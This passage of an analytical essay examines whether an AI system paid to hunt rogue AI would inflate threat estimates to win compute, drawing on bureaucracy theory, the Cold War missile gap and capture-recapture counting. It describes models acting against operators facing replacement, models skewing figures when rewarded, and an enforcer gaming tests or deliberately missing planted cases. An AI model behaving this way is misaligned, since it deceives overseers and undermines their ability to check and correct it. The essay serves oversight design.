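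Evidence for bureau-shaping is mixed too. In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) used interviews with 77 serving and retired senior British officials to study the "Next Steps" agencies, which took over much of the executive work of government departments from 1988. If Dunleavy were right, senior officials would have promoted the change to escape managing. Marsh and colleagues found that politicians had led it, that some officials liked managing, and that senior officials did more of it afterwards.

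Most direct tests of budget maximization have gone against Niskanen's model. The spending estimates Conybeare cited went against it, and McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, found that research on public employment did not support it either. Niskanen read the spending evidence as broadly favorable but contradictory. He put more weight on Romer and Rosenthal's studies of school districts in Oregon and New York. Where the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open, spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher than where it was large enough. This is good evidence that agencies can use a weak fallback to get more money, but weaker evidence of how much they want.

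Surveys of officials support the same conclusion as McGuire's tests. Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, found that senior American federal officials tended to favor less government spending than the public did, even in their own departments' fields. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, a study of the heads of state agencies, judged that most empirical tests had shown Niskanen's model to have limited validity. Weimer calls the record mixed and notes that every test must assume something about how closely the sponsor watches the bureau. A budget-holder should therefore check whether a particular agency or AI enforcer wants a larger budget rather than assume it.

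### Where an AI's demand for compute could come from

Compute is useful for almost anything an AI system might be trying to do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on how the law could hold AI agents accountable, describes a "resource constraint thesis", which says that every agent needs resources such as money and energy, and above all compute, because it cannot run without compute. The thesis builds on the older argument of instrumental convergence, which says that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means. An enforcer could use more compute to run more searches.

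The thesis shows that compute would be useful to an enforcer, but not that the enforcer will try to get it. A model that answers one query and then stops has little use for next year's budget. The thesis applies better to a system that pursues an aim over months, as a standing enforcer might. Even such an enforcer could ask for more compute honestly and show its evidence.

An enforcer might also overstate the threat because of what its training rewarded, even if it has no aim that involves compute. Suppose its developers decide that missing a rogue system is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, and reward it accordingly. It then does best to raise an alarm whenever the chance of a rogue system is above one in ten. This may be a sensible rule for alarms, but it would mislead a budget-holder who measured the threat by counting them. If the enforcer raises 1,000 alarms with an average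 probability of 25 percent, only about 250 of them are for actual rogue systems, so the count makes the threat look four times as large as it is. Training can also lead an enforcer to understate the threat. The watchdogs in *Safety Cases* would be penalized for unjustified reports, and a heavy enough penalty would make them report too little.

Budget decisions can favor exaggeration even if no enforcer responds to them. Two enforcers might start with equal compute and see the same evidence, while one habitually reports 20 percent more danger. If the budget-holder multiplies each enforcer's compute every year in proportion to the threat it reports, the one reporting more danger will have about twice as much compute as the other after four years, although neither has changed its behavior. In Bendor and Moe's simulation an agency learned from its rewards, but here the difference comes entirely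 from the budget-holder's decisions. A budget-holder could make the same mistake when upgrading a model, by keeping whichever version reported the most rogue systems. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about selection, and expect companies run by AI to become orderly over time because the badly governed ones will run out of money and compute. But this kind of selection favors whatever brings in resources, and for an enforcer that depends on what its budget-holder chooses to reward.

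The company that sells or runs the enforcer may have the clearest motive. Weimer explains that a private manager typically gets a share of any surplus as profit, whereas civil service rules deny it to an official. A vendor that charges by the amount of compute used can therefore gain from growth as Niskanen's officials could not. The vendor may also choose the training data, set the threshold for an alarm and write the enforcer's instructions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that firms that sell AI agents largely get the underlying models from other firms, so more than one company may gain. A government that ran its own enforcer in its own data center would avoid most of this, although the officials in charge might still want a larger program.

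### Reasons to expect an AI enforcer to be more honest than an agency

There is a good case that an AI enforcer would be easier to trust than a human agency. It has no salary, pension or hope of promotion. Its developers can train it for honesty, retrain it if they find it exaggerating, and give it one narrow task and no interest in next year's budget. A budget-holder can also make a thousand copies, show them all the same evidence and ask each a slightly different question without any copy knowing the others' answers, which is impossible with human officials. If all this worked, the budget-holder would know more about the enforcer's biases than governments usually know about those of their intelligence services.

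An AI enforcer has no career, but that removes only a weak reason to seek a larger budget, because salaries gave human officials little reason to seek one. Some models have also behaved in simulations as though they had something to lose. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models acted against their operators when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. It concludes that such behavior is avoidable only when neither condition is present. A smaller compute budget is much milder than replacement, so it may not provoke anything similar. But an enforcer that did try to protect its own operation would have a reason to resist cuts.

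A narrow task can make an enforcer more of a zealot. A finance minister knows that money spent on patrols could have gone to hospitals, but an enforcer trained only to catch rogue AI may give hospitals no weight. A narrow task is more useful when it limits what the enforcer reports. A detector that only scores individual events cannot inflate an estimate of the total threat, but someone else then has to produce that estimate.

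It helps that investigators can copy an AI enforcer and question it repeatedly. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why an AI agent has private information: it has seen material that its supervisor has not, nobody can easily work out its reasoning from its parameters, and its explanations may leave out part of that reasoning. A saved copy helps with the first problem, because an investigator can return to the same material and ask a different question. The investigator can also vary one detail of a question and see whether the answer changes.

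However, matching answers from many copies of an AI should not be counted as independent pieces of evidence. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes AI agents that competed for a shared resource of limited capacity and often asked for too much of it at the same time. It suggests that they saw patterns in 5 to 10 rounds of random history and, because they reasoned alike, reached the same wrong conclusion, even when they had different "personalities". The agents had no apparent wish to deceive, so an excessive request is poor evidence of a motive. Disagreement between copies is also hard to interpret. Gabison and Xian note that a model's behavior can change when someone paraphrases a prompt or runs the same prompt again.

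### What models do when a higher figure pays

Experiments can partly answer whether a model trained to be honest would stay honest when it gains by exaggerating. In the most relevant one, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), language models played the better-informed party in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver. Its instructions gave it an upward bias of between 0 and 0.12. Some instructions also told the model to maximize its payoff, and others told it that honesty was important.

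The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and logged 39,569 calls. With no bias, every model reported the number exactly. With a bias, the models tended to report the number plus the bias, so that 0.50 became 0.62 when the bias was 0.12. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The honesty instruction made a negligible difference. (The pooled results leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.)

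A receiver who knows the model's bias can subtract it and recover the true number, so this kind of exaggeration gains the model nothing. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (fully revealing), the models' messages averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, where Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts two vague messages and a score of 0.18. The newer models could be strategically vague when the researchers told them how many categories the theory called for, naming a correct category in 20 to 99 percent of messages. The older models almost never did. A budget-holder therefore can't assume that future enforcers will exaggerate so transparently.

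It isn't clear that the models were dishonest. A model told that it wants a result 0.12 above the truth may treat this as part of its assignment and add 0.12 to follow instructions. An instruction to be honest is also much weaker than training designed to make a model's estimates accurate whatever the stakes. But the experiment does show that the models' existing training did not stop them from skewing a figure once they were told it would help them.

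Other experiments suggest that the rules of a game affect how much misreporting benefits an agent. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents stated their preferences among possible partners, and a fixed mechanism paired them. Under the "Boston" mechanism, which gives priority to those who rank an option first, agents that misstated their preferences often got partners they liked better. Under another mechanism, EADA, misstating preferences often left agents worse off. The agents sometimes misreported even when it hurt them, so a budget-holder can't assume that an enforcer will be honest just because exaggeration wouldn't benefit it.

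*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found less cause for concern. Its agents wrote public comments that competitors could read and private comments for their own later use. Comparing the two showed how much the agents lied or withheld. Prompting them to be strategic had no significant effect on how closely the public and private comments agreed, and it increased the amount withheld by less than one word. But the experiment could not establish whether the agents were unwilling to deceive or unable to do it well, and deception and withholding increased as the task's structure became more complex.

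None of these agents weighed evidence about rogue AI and then asked a budget-holder for compute. In the Hasani Balyani experiment, the model knew the right answer, and the researchers could see exactly how much it had added. An enforcer would have to estimate the threat from incomplete evidence, so it could choose estimates toward the high end of a plausible range. The experiments make it reasonable to suspect that an enforcer would raise its estimates if it understood that this would help it, but they give no basis for guessing by how much.

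### Questions to ask about a particular system

A budget-holder can begin by asking the developer for the scoring rule used in training, because "we trained it to be accurate" is not a useful answer without it. The developer should be able to say how heavily training penalized a missed rogue system compared with a false alarm, and whether the people or programs that scored the enforcer's reports had the correct answers or only judged how convincing the reports were. If training favored alarms, the budget-holder can ask for the probability that each alarm is real and add these up to estimate the number of real ones. That estimate is only as good as the probabilities, so they need checking against cases with known answers.

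The budget-holder should next establish who gains if the enforcer grows. The contract will show whether the vendor earns more when the enforcer uses more compute, and the budget-holder should also ask about bonuses for the staff who run it. Friedman's surplus is a reason to check what happens to spare capacity. An enforcer or vendor that can put idle compute to other uses has a reason to ask for too much, even if it has no interest in more patrols. The budget-holder should also look at past upgrades. If earlier versions of the system were kept because they reported the most danger, the current one may have inherited the habit.

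Finally, the budget-holder can test whether the enforcer's estimates change when its funding depends on them. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on AI coding agents, provides a useful model for the design. It compared agents that had been told about their budget with agents that had not, and included a placebo sentence because any extra sentence in a prompt can alter behavior. For an enforcer, the tester would give fresh copies the same evidence and vary only what they learn about funding:

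- nothing;
- an irrelevant sentence of similar length;
- that compute is fixed whatever they report;
- that a higher estimate will bring more compute;
- that a higher estimate will bring less, perhaps because the work would go to another agency.

The version with fixed compute is the best baseline, because an enforcer that hears nothing about funding may assume that its reports affect its funding. Suppose the copies estimate 100 rogue systems on average when compute is fixed, 100 with the irrelevant sentence, and 115 when a higher estimate brings more compute. The prospect of funding has raised the estimate by 15 percent. In the patrol example, an exaggeration of that size would increase the budget from 2,400 to 3,300. If the estimate also falls when a higher figure would reduce the enforcer's compute, the evidence that it is responding to its own funding becomes much stronger. Each version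 needs many runs with different wording, since answers vary for trivial reasons.

The test also has to give the enforcer something to gain by exaggerating. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), a theoretical study of a planner dividing resources among agents, found that agents have the most to gain from overstating their needs when resources are neither scarce nor abundant. The planner limits large requests when resources are scarce, and agents get what they need without exaggerating when resources are plentiful. A test that offered the enforcer almost no extra compute, or as much as it could use, might therefore miss a bias that would appear under an ordinary budget.

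A change in the estimates is more informative than no change, because an enforcer that overstates threats could still pass. It might recognize the test and behave well for its duration. Training that rewarded alarms could also have raised all five estimates by the same amount.

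## What the missile gap shows about estimates made by interested parties

The missile gap is a useful test of how interest affects an estimate because historians can compare the American estimates of Soviet missile strength between 1957 and 1961 with the true numbers. The agencies involved wanted different things from the defense budget, worked from much the same evidence, and recorded their disagreements. All of them overestimated the Soviet force. The Air Force, which would build the land-based missiles to counter it, made the highest long-range forecasts. The documents only partly support the obvious explanation, that the Air Force wanted the money.

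### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, which Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. It then estimated the factory's floor space and assumed that the workers would get faster and that a second factory would open. By 1956 the official forecast was that the country could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 to carry out the attack analysts thought it was planning, so the forecast looked right.

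CIA economists tested the forecast against photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, which meant about half as many bombers.

The economists won the argument only after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. Analysts could now suppose that Soviet leaders had chosen missiles over bombers. In November, an official estimate put the Soviet force at as many as 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets rushed. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had essentially taken its number for bombers and applied it to missiles.

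Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, said that Soviet records show a leadership that knew it was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage.

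By the summer of 1958, American sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM launches, which suggested a slower program. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the real number was much higher. An interagency committee investigated and found no support for his claim, and it suspected that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier's company stood to gain from a larger Soviet program, but other people could check his claim because it was about past events, which they could not do with a forecast for 1962.

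In August 1959, Dulles convened the Hyland panel, a group of experts named after Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by then, but there had been 25. It concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, whereas analysts in 1957 had suspected a crash effort. Several members ran American missile programs and might have benefited from a more alarming answer. The panel still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

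### The estimate of February 1960

The panel's conclusion shaped NIE 11-8-59, which the intelligence agencies approved on 9 February 1960. A National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, gives the agencies' joint view and records dissents in footnotes. This one concentrated on missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. Parkinson and Potter set its forecasts beside the number of launchers that analysts later established:

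| Date | Actual launchers | Intelligence community | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | no figure | 10 | 10 |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed range for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Army and Navy preferred its low end, about 140 launchers, while the State Department, the Pentagon's Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned toward 200. The Air Force disagreed with the others about later years, expecting 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964.

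The agencies disagreed mainly about what Soviet leaders wanted, and neither side could point to a launch site outside the test range. The Office of the Historian's text of the estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, calls the judgment of Soviet goals its "critical feature". The majority thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, and to strike first if war seemed imminent. The head of Air Force intelligence, Major General James Walsh, thought it wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until it achieved this.

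Dulles had already defended the draft at a Senate hearing on 29 January. A year earlier, the secretary of defense had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The new secretary now said there was no gap, because analysts were estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, asked why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the CIA had gathered more evidence and understood the Soviet program better, but the senators remained skeptical. The senators, who helped control the budget, were pressing Dulles for a more alarming answer than he wanted to give.

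### The search for launchers

Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a new review of the evidence. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites, which it guarded closely. The review committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the material from his own service. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 possible locations. It confirmed one, the known test range. It classed four as possible and 12 as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

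More staff would not have settled the matter, because the analysts needed new evidence. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, told Dulles that only 10 to 12 people were working full time on deployment, but that doubling or tripling the effort would probably make little difference for a year or two. Dulles approved a task force of about 30 anyway, and after six months it reported no major breakthrough. A budget-holder might ask an AI enforcer the question Inlow answered candidly, which is whether more compute would find anything or only produce more analysis of the same data.

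The lack of confirmed sites was evidence against a large Soviet missile program, but the agencies disagreed about how strong that evidence was. CIA analysts asked American contractors what a large missile program involves and concluded that a Soviet one might need up to 500,000 construction workers. They found no sign of activity on that scale. The Air Force answered that the search had missed it. That was possible, because the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, had covered only part of the country.

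The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) judged that a typical site had four or six launchers and took 18 to 24 months to prepare. A force of 140 launchers in mid-1961 would therefore have needed at least 23 sites, all under construction by early 1960. If the search had a one-in-five chance of confirming each site, its chance of missing all 23 was 0.8²³, or about 0.6 percent. With a one-in-ten chance per site, the chance of missing them all was about 9 percent. This rough calculation assumes that the chances of missing each site were independent, but good concealment could have hidden many of them at once.

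On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 as he flew to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which turned out to be real. American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union then stopped, which ended the best opportunity to look for missiles there.

The agencies could not agree on one forecast for the next estimate, in August 1960, so the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gives three "illustrative" programs, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose 200, Dulles 400 and the Air Force 700. State and the Joint Staff took positions between Dulles and the Air Force. The drafters admitted that they lacked enough direct evidence and had relied partly on general reasoning about Soviet strategy. In one of 36 dissenting footnotes, the Army objected that much of the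 direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had lowered their estimate for mid-1961 since February, from about 140 launchers to 50. The Air Force had raised its estimate from 185 to 200.

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, began supplying the missing evidence that same month. Bird and Bird note that its first fully successful mission returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's missile force was practically nonexistent.

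The agencies absorbed the news slowly. In June 1961 they put the current force at 50 to 100 launchers at 10 to 15 sites, although they had reasonably good evidence for only two to four sites. The drafters explained that they had relied on their sense of the program's pace and had compared what they had detected with what they had probably missed. They were therefore assuming that their search had found somewhere between 13 and 40 percent of the real sites. The CIA (1961) acknowledged in an annex that estimates of bombers rested on good information about production and units, while estimates of missiles relied much more on indirect evidence. The Army and Navy thought there were only "a few" launchers, while the Air Force thought there were at least 120.

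By September, satellite photographs had confirmed three sites under construction, revealed a possible fourth and shown that many suspected areas were empty. One of the three, Yoshkar-Ola, and the possible fourth, near Kostroma, were in places nobody had suspected. The agencies believed they now had good intelligence on more than half of the territory most likely to contain missile sites. In the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. They also worked out that the first Soviet ICBM was reliable but too bulky to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had built only a few and waited for a smaller one. Earlier estimators had seen the Soviet Union testing the big missile and assumed it would deploy large numbers of them.

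The forecasts for mid-1963 show how each side responded to the new evidence. The true figure was 91.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | no dissent | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | no dissent | 250 |

### How far the budget explains the estimates

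Each service had a stake in the estimates of Soviet forces. A large Soviet force would justify more bombers and ICBMs for the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet force would weaken the Air Force's case. The Navy was also about to introduce its own nuclear missile, Polaris, on submarines that a Soviet first strike could not easily reach. In their overview, Bird and Bird write that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit from them.

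The Air Force's conduct fits that reading. It raised its forecast in 1960 while the Army and Navy were cutting theirs, and it was slow to share its list of suspected sites. Speakers at the Kennedy library said that it also leaked its figures to the press. Kaplan describes more extreme claims from its Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers and missiles. In briefings, the command's intelligence officers claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Such a claim can justify any number of American missiles, because the absence of visible Soviet missiles can be taken as evidence that they are hidden.

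But budgets cannot explain why everyone was wrong. The State Department did not buy missiles, yet it sided with the high estimates in 1960. In June 1961 it put the current Soviet force at 75 to 125, above the agreed range, and said there could be as many as 200. The CIA, which also bought no missiles, did want to establish itself in military analysis, which the armed services considered their own territory, but it could have done that with either a high or a low estimate.

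The February 1960 forecast for mid-1963 gives a rough idea of how much of the error was the Air Force's own. The Air Force's figure of 640 was 549 too high, and the middle of the agreed range, 400, was 309 too high. Agencies with no missiles to buy therefore shared more than half of the Air Force's error. This comparison may understate the Air Force's own share, because the other agencies had long depended on its data and methods, and some of its bias may have entered the agreed figure.

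The Air Force also justified its dissent by saying that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and a forecast of 640 launchers followed fairly naturally from that belief. Kaplan says that almost everyone in American intelligence thought the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike, and that CIA analysts hesitated to accept low counts partly because a dozen missiles could not do that. But an agency may find a belief easier to hold when it supports a larger budget. By September 1961 the Air Force was using its view of Soviet aims to support its higher count, arguing in part that "aggressive" Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. This comes close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann found in the case for invading Iraq.

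Testing for threat inflation requires comparing an interested party's estimate with those of disinterested observers who have the same evidence. The estimates from September 1961 allow the fairest comparison. By then the State Department had accepted the agreed range of 10 to 25 launchers for mid-1961, while the Air Force held to about 50. For mid-1963, the Air Force forecast 250, against an agreed 75 to 125. Both Air Force figures were twice the top of the agreed range, which is a large exaggeration but much smaller than comparing 640 with 91 would suggest. The exaggeration may still have been sincere. In a conversation that President Kennedy secretly recorded, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the "myth" of the gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

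From August 1960 on, the Army and Navy had the most accurate estimates, though they too had an interest in the answer. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their low figures seriously, partly because everyone could see what the two services would gain from them. Benjamin Friedman hopes that one service will correct another's exaggeration. That happened here, but the correction had little effect until satellites confirmed it. Anyone who judged the estimates by motive alone would have rejected the most accurate one along with the least accurate.

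### What carries over to AI enforcers

The strongest lesson for a budget-holder is that agreement between estimators is weak evidence if they share sources and assumptions. Analysts at RAND, which did research for the Air Force, tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles. Because RAND got its intelligence from the Air Force, they did not know that some agencies expected just 50. Outside reviewers of an AI enforcer could make the same mistake if all their data came from the enforcer. They might halve its estimate of the threat, believe they were being cautious, and still be several times too high.

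When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, President Eisenhower had an aide find out what had happened to the earlier bomber gap. The aide found that the old forecasts had assumed a second bomber factory that never opened and used mistaken production rates, and Eisenhower felt more confident in resisting the new alarm. A budget-holder could similarly keep an AI enforcer's old forecasts, along with the assumptions behind them, and see which ones failed. Using the results to discount every new forecast by a fixed amount would be unwise, since later American estimates of Soviet missile strength proved too low.

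A budget may stay high even after the estimate that justified it is corrected. By late 1961, American officials knew that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, but the country still went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs. Naftali said that when Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviet Union sped up and took the lead a few years later. It might be just as hard to take compute back from an AI enforcer after the threat that justified it had shrunk.

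The comparison has limits, because missile sites were unusually easy to count once someone could photograph them. They were large, fixed complexes next to railroad lines, and Plesetsk appeared to have housing for at least 5,000 people. Even the simpler sites took about two years to build, so a photograph taken in June was still useful in September. Analysts also had a map of the Soviet Union, so they could say what share of the likely territory they had searched.

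Rogue AI would offer few of these advantages. A copy of a program can move to another machine in minutes and looks much like any other file until someone examines it. Nobody has a complete map of the computers where it might be. A search could cover half of the known machines and still find far fewer than half of the copies, if the rogue system avoided the places being searched. The result would also go out of date quickly, because a copy could move into a data center the day after it was searched.

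The budget-holder might also have no equivalent of CORONA, the satellites that let the CIA test Air Force claims without relying on the Air Force. An AI enforcer may run the only sensors able to detect rogue AI. More powerful sensors would then improve the enforcer's knowledge without helping the budget-holder check the enforcer's reports.

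## Making an independent threat assessment

An independent threat assessment is an estimate of the threat by a body that gains nothing from a higher figure and has its own access to evidence. Satellite photographs gave the CIA that kind of access in 1961. An AI enforcer's budget-holder would have to arrange it by paying an assessor to examine the enforcer's evidence and to search for rogue AI using separate sensors. Nobody appears to have done this yet, but epidemiologists have a similar problem when they count drug users or unregistered deaths, and much of their method applies here.

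### The procedure

The assessor would take six steps, in this order:

1. Get the enforcer to state its claim in countable terms. Nobody can check a report that "rogue AI is spreading rapidly", but an assessor can check whether 400 rogue instances were running on certain networks at noon on 1 March. (An instance is one running copy of a program.) The claim needs a rule for what counts as rogue, and for whether identical copies count separately.
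2. Obtain the raw evidence, such as activity logs and copies of the suspect programs. A summary contains only what the enforcer put into it.
3. Check a random sample of the claims. The assessor should draw the sample, and only after the enforcer has handed over its complete list, so that the enforcer cannot offer its strongest cases.
4. Run a separate search with other sensors. If the search uses AI, the model should come from a different developer, because models of common origin may overlook the same things.
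5. Combine the results into an estimate of the total.
6. Publish the estimate with its range of error and the assumptions behind it.

### A worked example

Suppose an enforcer claims that there are 400 rogue instances and lists them. The assessor picks 50 entries at random, studies the evidence for each, and finds that 20 are rogue instances and 30 are harmless programs. Since 40 percent of the sample is rogue, about 160 of the 400 entries probably are too.

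This result alone does not show that the enforcer inflated the threat, because honest error could also produce an inaccurate list. The assessor should ask how likely the enforcer thought each entry was to be a rogue instance when it made the list. If it gave them 90 percent on average, its detector was badly wrong. If it gave them 40 percent and still reported 400 rogue instances, it claimed more than its own evidence supported.

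The list may also leave out real rogue systems. The assessor's separate search finds 60 real systems, of which 48, or 80 percent, are already on the enforcer's list. If the list also includes 80 percent of the real systems that the assessor did not find, then its 160 real entries are 80 percent of the total, which is about 200.

Biologists devised this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then see what share of a later catch is marked. Epidemiologists use lists of people instead of catches. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the usual formula for two lists, which multiplies the two counts and divides by the number of cases they share. Here the estimated total is 160 × 60 ÷ 48, or 200 cases.

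*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official death records with church records, used a version of the formula that directly estimates how many cases both sources missed. It multiplies the number of cases found only in one source by the number found only in the other, then divides by the number found in both. In the example, 112 real instances are only on the enforcer's list, 12 are only in the assessor's search, and 48 are in both. The formula gives 112 × 12 ÷ 48, or 28 instances that neither search found. This estimate depends entirely on the method's assumptions.

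Chance also affects the total, because both percentages come from samples. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is about 17 percent of the value for the share of real entries and about 6 percent for coverage. Combining the two (by squaring them, adding, and taking the square root) gives about 18.5 percent, or 37 instances on the estimate of 200. Two standard errors either way gives an approximate 95 percent range of about 130 to 270, well below the enforcer's 400.

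Most of this uncertainty comes from having checked only 50 entries. Checking 100 would reduce the standard error from 37 to about 28. Doubling the separate search, so that it found 120 instances instead of 60, would reduce it only to about 36. To reduce random error, an assessor with money left over should therefore usually spend it on checking more of the list.

### When both searches miss the same systems

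The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that finding a system in one doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. The French study of homeless deaths gives three other conditions. Researchers must match cases correctly between the lists, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the population must not change between counts. The study easily met the last condition because it counted people who had already died.

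Each of these conditions would be harder to meet with rogue AI. Instances can copy themselves or move between searches, so the two searches should cover the same networks at the same time. When copies are identical, it is also difficult to tell whether both searches found the same instance. If the assessor failed to recognize 8 of the 48 shared instances, the counted overlap would fall to 40 and the estimated total would rise to 240.

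Unequal chances of detection cause a more serious error. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that they create positive dependence between lists, which means that a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 200 rogue systems, 100 careless and 100 well hidden. Each search finds 80 percent of the careless systems and 10 percent of the hidden ones, for a total of 90. About 64 careless systems and one hidden one turn up in both searches. The formula then gives 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125, instead of the true 200.

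Systems that neither search can detect have no effect on the estimate. If there were 100 of them in the 400-instance example, the true total would be 300, but the calculation would still give 200 with a standard error of 37. The published range covers only sampling error, and the assessor should say so next to it.

*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* combined capture-recapture with checks on whether listed cases of whooping cough were real, the same combination the assessor uses here. The researchers expected milder cases to be harder to find, because doctors are less likely to test for them, and they chose a formula that estimates a lower bound. An assessor of rogue AI should also treat its total as a probable minimum, if it has matched the instances correctly.

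Dependence can also come from how people compile the lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the other registers, so a case in one source tends to appear in the others. Similarly, an assessor that began its search from the enforcer's leads would mostly find systems already on the enforcer's list, conclude that the list's coverage was excellent, and underestimate the total.

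Negative dependence makes the estimated total too high. If the assessor looked mainly in places the enforcer had neglected, the overlap might be 24 instead of 48, and the formula would give 400. The assessor would appear to have confirmed the enforcer's claim, even though the sample had shown that most of the list was wrong. The separate search should therefore cover a random selection of the machines in question, whether or not the enforcer has searched them.

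Testing whether two searches are independent requires a third source, according to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*. The French review of databases also recommends at least three sources, although only one of the studies it examined had used that many. Suppose a third search finds 50 real instances, 30 of which are on the enforcer's list and 15 of which the assessor's search also found. If the list and the assessor's search were independent, about 9 of the 50 would be in both (30 × 15 ÷ 50). If 14 are in both, the two tend to find the same systems, and the estimate of 200 is too low.

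### Planted test cases

An assessor can also measure coverage by planting test cases, which are harmless programs that imitate the rogue AI behavior a detector should notice. Suppose the assessor hides 50 on the monitored networks without telling the enforcer, and the enforcer finds 30. Coverage is then 60 percent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. At that rate, the 160 real entries imply about 267 rogue instances instead of 200. The gap between 60 and 80 percent is probably too large to be chance. Both searches may have been missing real systems that resemble the harder test cases, or the test cases may have been harder to find than real rogue AI.

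The advantage of this method is that the assessor knows how many test cases exist, including those that nobody finds. The assessor can also vary how well it hides them. If 25 of the 50 were carelessly hidden and 25 were well hidden, the enforcer might have found 24 of the first group and only 6 of the second. The overall detection rate of 60 percent would describe neither group, and the estimate of the total would depend on which group the real systems were more like. The method also cannot test for ways of hiding that the assessor has not thought of.

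An enforcer that could recognize the test cases could miss them on purpose, since a low detection rate would make the undetected threat look larger. The assessor could make this difficult by building test cases from captured rogue systems with the dangerous parts disabled, so that an enforcer that ignored them would have to ignore many real systems too. The assessor should also compare how the enforcer handles test cases and real cases of similar difficulty.

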